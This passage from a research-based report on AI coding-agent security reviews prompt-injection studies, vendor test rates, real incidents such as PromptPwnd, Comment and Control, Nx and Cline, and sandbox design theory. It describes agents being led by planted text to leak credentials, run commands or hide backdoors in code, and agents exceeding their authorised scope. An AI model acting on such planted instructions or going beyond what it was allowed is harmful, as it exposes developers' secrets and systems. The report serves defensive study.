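- Anyone can usually open an issue on a public project, and the project's maintainers may ask an agent to read it.
- Web pages and chat messages reach agents that browse or summarise. Cursor before version 2.0 could follow instructions on a website and run commands without approval (CVE-2026-31854).
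- Tool descriptions come from whoever runs the MCP server. That person can change a description after the user has approved the tool.
- Skills are packaged instructions for a particular kind of job. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries.

Attackers have already used some of these routes against live projects. Most controlled tests cover only one or two of them, so a low success rate for attacks through web pages doesn't show that an agent is safe when it uses skills written by strangers.

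### University tests with fixed attacks

In mid-2025, a team led from Singapore Management University ran an early large test of coding editors, described in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Their program, AIShellJack, opened a project containing a poisoned rule file, prompted the editor's agent to refactor the code, and recorded every command the agent ran. The team took 314 harmful goals from a public library of security tests, put each one in the same standard wording, and tested them on Cursor and GitHub Copilot with automatic approval switched on and no commands blocked. They did 2,826 runs, with no repeats.

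On one TypeScript project, the attacks succeeded in 83.4% of runs when Cursor chose the model automatically and in 41.1% when Copilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across five projects, the success rate against Cursor ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%.

The success criterion was loose enough that an attack could count if the agent ran commands containing only a fifth of the expected elements. But when the team checked 339 runs by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. A strict criterion would therefore still leave the top figure at about 75%, down from 84%.

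The goals also varied in how harmful they were. Agents complied with 91.1% of the attacks that gathered information about the machine, some of which only listed its settings. They complied with 25 of the 45 exfiltration attacks (55.6%).

In a smaller experiment with 20 of the attacks, changing what the user asked for made little difference, but removing the words that gave the planted task priority over other work cut successes from 15 to 0 in one version and to 1 in another. Training a model to distrust such phrasing could have sharply reduced the headline success rate, at least until attackers found new wording.

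The team also tested whether blocking the terminal would be enough. They changed the planted instructions to have the agent put the harmful commands into the project's source code, and in 277 of 314 runs the agent wrote code containing them. A developer who later ran the program would also run the attack. Requiring approval for terminal commands wouldn't help, because developers routinely run their own projects.

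In November 2025, researchers at the New York Institute of Technology used four poisoned tool descriptions to compare seven development tools that connect to MCP servers (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*). The descriptions were designed to make a development tool read secret files, log the user's activity, display a disguised link, or download and run a script. The researchers graded each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe, and did not calculate success rates.

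| Tool | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Cursor's result is bad enough to stand out even in so few tests. The other differences between agents mean less. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because a terminal can't display a disguised link. Cline and Cursor ran the script only when the user explicitly told them to, so that test partly measured whether the agents obey the user.

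The tools also ran different models, and several refusals came from the model, not from a check in the tool. Yet Claude Desktop and Continue, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read the secret files, while Claude Code with the same model got only a partial grade. Huang and colleagues judged the tools' sandboxes from documentation and did not test them.

### What the OpenClaw figure measures

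Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, report much weaker protection for sandboxes. The Shandong University team tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands and edits files on the user's machine with whatever model the user connects. Across six models, the defences stopped sandbox escape in only 17% of cases on average.

That average comes from three scenarios, in which the testers asked the agent to reach a file outside its working folder through a relative path, an absolute path or a symbolic link. With six models, this gives 18 outcomes, so 17% means about three refusals. During these baseline tests, the testers logged attempts to leave the folder but did not block them. Without an enforced boundary, the tests showed only whether a model would decline the request.

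A model has little reason to decline a request to read a system file, because doing so can be a sensible part of a coding task and the request doesn't look harmful. The result shows that developers can't rely on a model to stay in its folder if nothing enforces the limit. It doesn't show how well Seatbelt or bubblewrap works.

The full study had 47 hostile scenarios, including disguised commands and requests for administrator access. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83.0% of them, GPT 5.3 Codex 48.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 17.0%. Many of the scenarios were direct requests from the user, so the rates don't measure resistance to prompt injection.

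Shan and colleagues give results by model for one injection, in which the agent had to summarise a file containing hidden instructions to send out the machine's environment variables. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 followed the hidden instructions, and GPT 5.3 Codex's behaviour varied between runs.

The team then added a layer that flagged risky commands for human approval. It stopped eight more attacks for GPT 5.3 Codex, but only one of the 39 that DeepSeek V3.2 had let through. The team left tests with real human reviewers for future work. These gains may be overstated, given how often Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

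### How a low rate grows over many attempts

A real attacker can try more than once. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted text succeeds in 2% of attempts. The chance that two attempts in a row fail is 98% of 98%, or about 96%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that chance is 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100.

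The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of success in another. Attempts on the same target often aren't. At the extreme, the attack might always work on 2% of targets and never on the rest, in which case a hundred attempts on one target would achieve no more than one. An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts, because each failure helps them write the next injection.

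In tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, a very strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 0.2% success rate against Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time in a separate test, where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

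| Model | One attempt | After repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates rise substantially with repeated attempts, but in every row they are below the prediction, so some targets resisted attacks that worked on others. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate therefore overstates the risk to a well-defended target.

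An attacker who doesn't care which developers are affected can plant text in a popular package and wait for agents to read it. If 10,000 agents read the text and it has a 0.2% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect about 20 successes on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent.

### Newer results from developers

Anthropic publishes the results of prompt injection tests in its system cards, which report on a model's testing and risks. The table of contents of the Claude Sonnet 5 card lists attacks by outside testers, a live bug bounty, and a coding test with adaptive attackers.

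VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic used adaptive attackers, so the result is much stronger evidence than resisting fixed attack texts would be. Still, 200 straight failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, if the attempts were independent. A constrained environment may also give an attacker fewer openings than a developer's own machine.

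Prompt injections often succeeded against the same model when it operated a graphical interface, and extra safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anyone quoting a model's injection rate therefore needs to specify the task.

More recent models seem to have kept or extended the gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it performed at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, though it also notes one way the new model is worse than earlier ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding. It was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of graphical tasks.

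The best available comparison between developers uses the Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that mix coding, other tool use and graphical tasks. The Space Lab gives these success rates after 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

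The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports these figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the number for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes only from The Space Lab, a less established source. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. It also combines coding and graphical tasks, and the rates for coding alone may be lower.

Anthropic benefits commercially from a comparison that its own model wins. But it also published the 78.6% failure rate, which makes it less likely that it reports only favorable results.

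### Why the figures differ

The share of attacks blocked depends heavily on the model. In the OpenClaw study, it ranged from 17% to 83% across models tested with the same agent program and scenarios. Models also improve quickly, so AIShellJack's results, which come from Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and whichever model Cursor selected in mid-2025, are a poor guide to current models.

The editor also affects how often attacks succeed. In AIShellJack, Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The testers had turned off command approval in both editors, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the instructions each editor gives the model. With approval turned on, a person might have stopped some of the commands.

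Extra safeguards can also make attacks less likely to succeed. When Opus 5 used a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards. With auto mode's probes and classifier switched on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. This wasn't a coding test, but Claude Code uses the same kinds of safeguards.

Fixed attacks can make a defence look far better than it is. Maloyan and Namiot's survey compares published results for six systems that detect planted instructions. In the original tests, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time against each system. Against adaptive attackers, the rates rose to between 78% and 93%. The survey needs some caution, because it says exfiltration was the most successful type of attack in AIShellJack, when it was the least. But a rise is still plausible, since the adaptive attackers could keep revising their texts until one worked.

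Tests also differ in whether they measure if a model refuses a malicious user, ignores a planted instruction, or both. These are separate abilities. In tests that included Claude Code, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, yet it did at least as well as Opus 5 against injection. A score that combines the two, like the overall OpenClaw rate, can't show which ability a model lacks.

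| Test | Who ran it | Could attackers adapt? | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack, 2025 | University researchers | No | The agent ran a matching command | 41–84% of attacks succeeded |
| Seven MCP tools, 2025 | University researchers | No | The attack completed without detection | 5 of 28 outcomes unsafe, 7 partial |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | University researchers | No | Nothing blocked the hostile action | 17–83% of scenarios blocked, depending on the model |
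| Opus 4.6 in coding, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | The injection succeeded | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | Gray Swan's test, with results from Anthropic | Apparently not; it used a set collection of attacks | At least one injection in 15 succeeded | 2–20%, depending on the model |

### What the rates mean for the sandbox

The newest figures support the view that models now resist injection well enough for the sandbox to be a second line of defence. If the model almost never follows planted text, the sandbox will rarely have to stop anything. A developer coding with a current Anthropic model with its safeguards on probably faces a far smaller risk than AIShellJack's 84% suggests.

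This view depends heavily on which model the developer uses. In the Gray Swan comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was ten times that of Opus 5, and three of the six models in the OpenClaw study followed a plain injection. Many coding tools let users switch models, which they sometimes do to save money, but the keys on the machine stay the same.

Injection tests also leave out attacks that don't need a model to follow planted text. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user supplied the harmful instructions, and neither malicious hooks nor the SneakPeek flaw needed an injection.

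The opposing view is that the sandbox is the main defence as long as any attacks succeed, because attackers can keep trying and a developer can't take back a stolen secret. A working network restriction blocks an unapproved address however many times an attacker tries. The OpenClaw result also supports this view, because models often don't treat going outside a folder as wrong.

For secrets and files outside the project, the second view is more convincing. Better models still matter there, because sandboxes have flaws and some are hard to exploit without a prompt injection. Claude Code's worktree escape, for example, worked reliably only when an injection led the model into it.

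A sandbox can do much less inside the project, because it has to let the agent edit source code and can't separate useful changes from backdoors. AIShellJack planted instructions for agents to hide harmful commands in a source file, where a sandbox would normally let them write. Only a model that didn't follow the instructions, or a person who read the code before running it, could have stopped the attack.

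## Attacks and demonstrations on agents in real use

Controlled tests measure how often a model follows planted instructions, but not whether anyone plants them outside a laboratory. Evidence on that comes from products in everyday use. In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a product as shipped, normally with test credentials, and reports the flaw. This shows that the attack works, but not that anyone has tried it for gain. In a real attack, someone exposes other people's machines or data without permission.

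Many of the best-documented cases began in automated build pipelines, not on a developer's laptop.

### Why agents in build pipelines are exposed

A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases a project's code. On GitHub, maintainers usually set one up with GitHub Actions by writing a workflow, a file that lists the steps and the event that starts them. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine called a runner. Some maintainers now put coding agents into workflows to sort new issues or review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

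Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, so the agent reads text from strangers. The workflow also gives it credentials, usually a key for the model and a token for the repository. Nobody is present to refuse a permission prompt, so maintainers have to approve the agent's tools in advance. Submitting the text can start the workflow, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to open a poisoned file.

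The default settings limit this exposure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ready-made workflow steps for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggered them has write access to the repository. A maintainer can turn that check off with one setting, although a Codex workflow becomes vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakens a second setting. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows started by pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of the project, but some projects use a trigger that grants access anyway.

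### PromptPwnd

Aikido Security, which sells tools for scanning code, described an early case in December 2025. Google's repository for Gemini CLI used a Gemini model to sort incoming issues, and the workflow copied each issue's title and text into the prompt. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* explains how Aikido made a private copy of the repository with test credentials and filed an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions and wrote its credentials into the issue, including a GitHub token that could change the project's code. In a public repository, any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

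Google had already restricted the agent to four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Together, these harmless-looking commands were enough to publish a secret. An allowlist of commands has the same weakness as an allowlist of domains, because an attacker can misuse the commands or domains that the agent needs for its job.

Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, and that once a maintainer opens a Claude Code workflow to everyone, an attacker can almost always steal a privileged token. The firm benefits from alarming findings, and Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows are confirmed to be exploitable. CyberScoop also reports his claim that this was the first evidence of prompt injection affecting real projects on GitHub.

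### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, who had reported two network flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, published a demonstration of attacks on three AI coding tools in April 2026. He began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's workflow for checking pull requests, and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He called the method Comment and Control because the attacker sends instructions and receives the stolen data entirely through GitHub.

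ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. The Anthropic workflow put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and gave the agent every credential in its environment. A hostile title led Claude to collect the credentials and post them as a "security finding" in a public comment. The Gemini agent posted its API key in the same way. Copilot's agent starts only when someone assigns it an issue, but the attacker could put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning it would see only a harmless request.

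An attacker could have obtained keys for the AI services, GitHub tokens and any other secret available to the workflow. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties.

| Agent | Where the attacker planted text | Company's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Rated it 9.4 (critical), blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | $100 |
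| Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | Added protective instructions to the prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden part of an issue | First closed the report, then reopened it and called the cause a known architectural limitation | $500 |

None of these responses separates the agent's credentials from text written by strangers. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had left its agent's tools unchanged and that the attack on Anthropic's workflow should still work in principle. The second claim is his judgment of the design, since he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

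Anthropic replied that its workflow "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is reasonable for a team that reviews only its colleagues' changes, but public projects receive pull requests from strangers, and those most need a security review.

Copilot's case shows that a network restriction gives little protection when credentials can leave through a host the agent needs. GitHub had added a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch secrets in its commits, and a firewall that allowed only listed hosts. The researchers got past all three. The credentials left in an ordinary push to GitHub, which the firewall has to allow for Copilot to work. Keeping the real credentials off the runner, as Anthropic's hosted sessions do with the developer's GitHub credential, would have protected them better.

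### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an intruder got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to a GitHub token in the configuration of an automated build service. The token had wider permissions than it needed. The intruder used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

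The code was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent on the user's machine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). The call failed only because the intruder had made a syntax error. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, replaced the credentials and released version 1.85.0 without the code.

BeyondMachines reports that the intruder contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". AWS first described an attempt to alter the extension's code, then stated in an updated bulletin that the malicious code had gone out to users.

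A sandbox around the agent's shell commands would not have kept the code off users' machines, because an editor extension runs with the user's access. If the code had worked, a sandbox around the whole command-line agent might have limited the damage, as long as the extension couldn't start the agent outside the sandbox. The original fault was in a build credential's permissions.

### The Nx packages

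The attack on Nx, a build tool with about six million installations a week, did far more harm. Developers install Nx from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages there.

The attackers got in through a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. The workflow pasted each title into a shell command, so any commands in the title ran on the runner. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, the attackers used this to take a GitHub token, ran the project's publishing workflow with a malicious script, and stole that workflow's npm token. No language model was involved at this stage. The weakness resembles the one in Claude Code Security Review, except that the untrusted text went to a shell instead of a model.

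Installing a malicious version ran a script that searched the machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script then looked for installed AI agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started them, with their permission checks switched off, to help with the search. It uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

*s1ngularity* (2025), a report by the cloud security company Wiz, counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of cloud credentials and npm tokens, and about 20,000 files in the leaked data. GitHub disabled the repositories after about eight hours, but others could have copied them by then. On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used the stolen tokens to make public more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to more than 400 users and organisations.

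The maintainers say the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, says just over five. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

Wiz saw the AI-assisted search succeed in hundreds of cases, though the models' safeguards sometimes stopped it. Wiz's counts don't separate what the agents found from what the script could have found without them. The script already had the user's access, so the agents gave the attackers a more flexible search tool but no new permissions.

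An agent's own permission settings could not have protected these users, because malware running as the user can start the agent with any options. A sandbox around the package installation could have prevented the upload by keeping credentials out of the script's reach or blocking connections to GitHub. But many developers install packages from an ordinary terminal, and Claude Code's sandbox did not come out until October. Wiz also found that the malware often arrived through the Nx extension for VS Code, which a sandbox for agent commands doesn't cover.

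The maintainers repaired their publishing process by replacing the long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to their build pipeline. A person now also has to approve each release with a second authentication factor.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, the same month that Aikido described the danger, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. They let any GitHub user trigger it and gave Claude access to a shell.

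The security researcher Adnan Khan soon noticed the problem and described it in *Clinejection*. A stranger could run code on the runner by putting instructions in an issue's title. The agent's GitHub token could not change the project's code, but the workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later runs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files in the cache that would expose the credentials for releasing Cline when the publishing workflow loaded them.

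In this attack, as in many of the sandbox escapes, a confined process wrote something that a more trusted process later used. The temporary runner and the restricted token worked as intended, but the attack went through the cache. A sandbox with no access to the cache would have stopped the attack. Leaving out the shell would have been simpler, since an agent can sort issues without one.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the planted command in every attempt. He used Claude Opus 4.5, which had done far better in Gray Swan's tests. A request to install a package probably looked like part of the task, so the benchmark's average was a poor guide to how the agent would behave in this workflow.

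Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He got no useful answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026), staff then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so they believed the exposed one was gone.

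On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the Shandong University tests. The release was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The company says nobody took user data, and it found no other unauthorised release.

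Cline is the strongest candidate for a real compromise that began with a prompt injection, but neither account proves that it did. As Khan says, the issue workflow is the most obvious way for the intruder to have got the token. Once the intruder had it, no sandbox on a user's machine could have stopped the release, though a sandbox around the installation might have kept OpenClaw off the machine.

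### Later cases in 2026

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's statement that the copy was available for about 11 hours, affected up to 5,000 users, and was not Anthropic's work. Cursor removed the copy and rebuilt the marketplace.

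The extension tried to give the attacker remote access over SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) says the extension also sent out details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. From the names, the attacker could tell which machines were worth returning to. According to Cursor, a key step in setting up remote access needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines.

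The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user asked Claude to do anything, so Claude Code's sandbox and permission prompts played no part. The fault was in how the extension reached users. The attacker took advantage of the product's name but did not exploit a flaw in the product.

A second October case is closer to the attacks that researchers test. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an article on anoni.net, reports that Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder written to make Codex install a malicious package. A sandbox could matter a great deal here, because Codex's 2025 defaults would have blocked the download or required approval.

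### What is known about exploitation

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. Its additions in August 2026 included Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added seven more on 2 September, including flaws in LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models. Neither report names a coding agent among the additions, though they cover only part of the catalogue. Langflow and LiteLLM often run as servers that attackers can find and reach over the internet, which is rarely true of an agent on a laptop.

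CISA's catalogue does include tampering with developers' tools, such as the malicious code in Trivy, a security scanner, which was added in an alert reproduced by ThreatBeat. However, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-8217* reports that CISA assessed exploitation of the Amazon Q release as "none", presumably because the malicious code an intruder put into it never worked. CISA could not list Comment and Control because it has no CVE. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that none of the three companies issued one or published an advisory.

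Most published flaws in coding agents are not known to have been exploited. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* found no reports of real attacks using Comment and Control, and CISA found no sign that Claude Code's worktree flaw had been exploited. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against large, easily noticed campaigns, but weak evidence against quiet theft. Sending a stolen key through a permitted service looks like normal traffic, and few people read the workflow logs where a stolen credential might appear.

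The attacks that did become public were easy to notice. The Nx malware put its victims' secrets in public repositories and tried to shut down their computers when they opened a new terminal. The Amazon Q intruder went to the press, and the Cline intruder installed a program that users could see.

The Cline case also shows how easily a quieter intruder could have gone unnoticed. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, before he published the flaw. On 10 February, an anonymous person told him they had working credentials for publishing Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases. It was right about the releases, but the exposed token worked for another six days.

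Incidents can't give a rate of attack because nobody knows how many agents read hostile text without harm, or how many thefts sandboxes prevented. A blocked connection usually leaves only an error message. The record also excludes unauthorised access by models under evaluation, which involves no outside attacker.

The confirmed attackers tampered with software that developers install, which can reach thousands of machines at once. None is known to have used a sandbox escape or a command-filter bypass like those researchers have published. Attackers may have had little need for a sandbox escape so far, especially while many developers run their agents without a sandbox.

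## What security theory says about agent sandboxes

Most flaws in coding agents belong to types that security researchers described long before these agents existed. That earlier theory helps explain why a mistake that developers have patched in one place reappears in another, and it suggests which protections would stop a whole group of attacks at once.

### Acting with someone else's authority

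A coding agent is an unusually clear example of a confused deputy because it holds the developer's access to files and accounts while reading text written by strangers. When it runs a command, the operating system receives only a request from the developer's account, with no record of whether the developer or a comment in a downloaded package prompted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid key may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised there.

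A sandbox limits what an attacker can do through an agent. It doesn't restrict permitted actions according to whose purpose they serve, so an attacker can still misuse any access the agent keeps.

Several of the sandbox escapes also involved a second deputy, outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a confined program chose a file outside the project, and the Edit tool used its own access to replace it. Cursor's Python extension acted similarly when it ran an interpreter that the agent had altered.

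### Checks that go out of date

In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, a program checks something that then changes before the program acts on the result. The gap between check and use can be very short, as it was between Claude Code's last check of a path and its write to the file (CVE-2026-88968). It can also last for weeks, as when an MCP server's operator changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool.

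*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) treats both cases, and permissions that outlast the task they were granted for, as the same problem. It describes two attempts to deal with it. PORTICO, a research system, gives an agent permission for one subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. Another team tested agents on 66 tasks and found that combining three defences cut the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8%. Most of the flaws remained, so it's better to remove the gap where possible, as Jha proposed for Claude Code's file tools.

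Rashidi also puts CVE-2025-59536 in this group, though it fits only loosely. Claude Code started a repository's MCP servers before the user had answered the trust dialog, so no earlier answer could have gone out of date.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three capabilities together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find a secret and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

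Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a design rule. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta's rule is wider than Willison's because "changing state" covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

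An ordinary coding session on a laptop has all three properties, because the project includes packages written by strangers, the machine holds keys, and the agent edits files and runs commands. Blocking the network removes one part of Willison's trifecta, but it doesn't satisfy Meta's rule because the agent still has to change files. Most coding agents would therefore need supervision under the rule, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

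Counting properties within one session also misses some attacks. In CVE-2026-25725, code in the sandbox planted a settings file that did harm when the user next started Claude Code. The diagram that Conffab reproduces overstates the rule by labeling any combination of two properties "safe". In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the harmful instruction was in the user's own prompt, which a developer applying the rule would probably have counted as trusted.

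### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The system around it should enforce the rules on every action, without relying on the model to comply. The paper bases this partly on the fact that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image-recognition models and have since done the same with language models. It accepts that a more robust model helps the other defences, but holds that security must not depend on the model alone.

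The paper applies five older principles to eleven known attacks. These examples show the kind of defence each principle leads to:

| Principle | What it requires | Known attack | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the access its task needs | A web page led Devin to expose its file system online through a testing tool | Restrict the tool to safe network ports, with limits that only someone outside the sandbox can change |
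| Tamper resistance | Untrusted code can't alter the parts that enforce the rules | Amp changed its own settings | Make those settings unwritable for the agent |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes a check | Control codes in a model's output hijacked the user's terminal | Remove dangerous codes before the terminal receives them |
| Secure information flow | Secrets can't reach places that shouldn't have them | Planted text led Devin to send out its stored secrets | Block unapproved servers, and deny access to secret files unless the task needs them |
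| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | A web page got an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal | Require consent before text moves from the browser to the terminal |

The paper classifies all eleven attacks as breaking the information-flow principle and six as breaking least privilege. The classification is inconsistent, though, because the summary lists two broken principles for an attack on Cursor while the detailed account lists four. The researchers also chose the defences after the attacks were public, so their analysis shows that the principles fit known attacks but doesn't show that following them would prevent new ones.

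Some of the defences are hard to build because an agent's needs change with each request. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent might fix a test in one request and update a database in the next. The rules people have in mind can also be hard to express as events a computer can check. An operating system can block access to a file, but it can't apply a rule such as "don't share sensitive data".

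Developers could ask a second model to write the rules or judge each action. According to the paper, this makes enforcement unpredictable again, because an attacker can try to deceive the second model too. Claude Code's auto mode has this weakness, which is a good reason to keep the sandbox on when using it.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own made a similar distinction in 2026, when it added a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, its rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that needed an unsafe mode. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the developers already knew about some of those in Claude Code and Codex.

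### What the research leaves untested

Rashidi's review covers 39 papers published from 2023 to 2026, 17 of them in the last year. It sorts them into 17 categories by the protection or problem they study. Access control and escape tests have six papers each, isolation has five, and MCP has four. Eight categories have only one paper each. One of these is control of outgoing network traffic, which is surprising given how many attacks end with a stolen key.

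Rashidi finds five gaps:

- Researchers don't test isolation and access control against each other. None of the eleven papers on the two subjects compares them on a shared benchmark.
- New defences don't face failures that researchers have already measured. One project tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.
- Work on out-of-date checks and work on MCP rarely meet, although the two problems are closely related.
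- Designers of access controls assume that whoever writes the policy gets it right.
- No access-control paper deals with agents that do more than the user asked. In one benchmark, removing the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised the rate of such behaviour in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%.

The first gap matters most for sandboxes. Isolation limits what a process can reach, while access control determines which actions are allowed. In CVE-2026-88968, the sandbox and the permission check each worked as intended, but the outside file changed because both were operating on the same folder at the same time. Either protection could have passed a test on its own.

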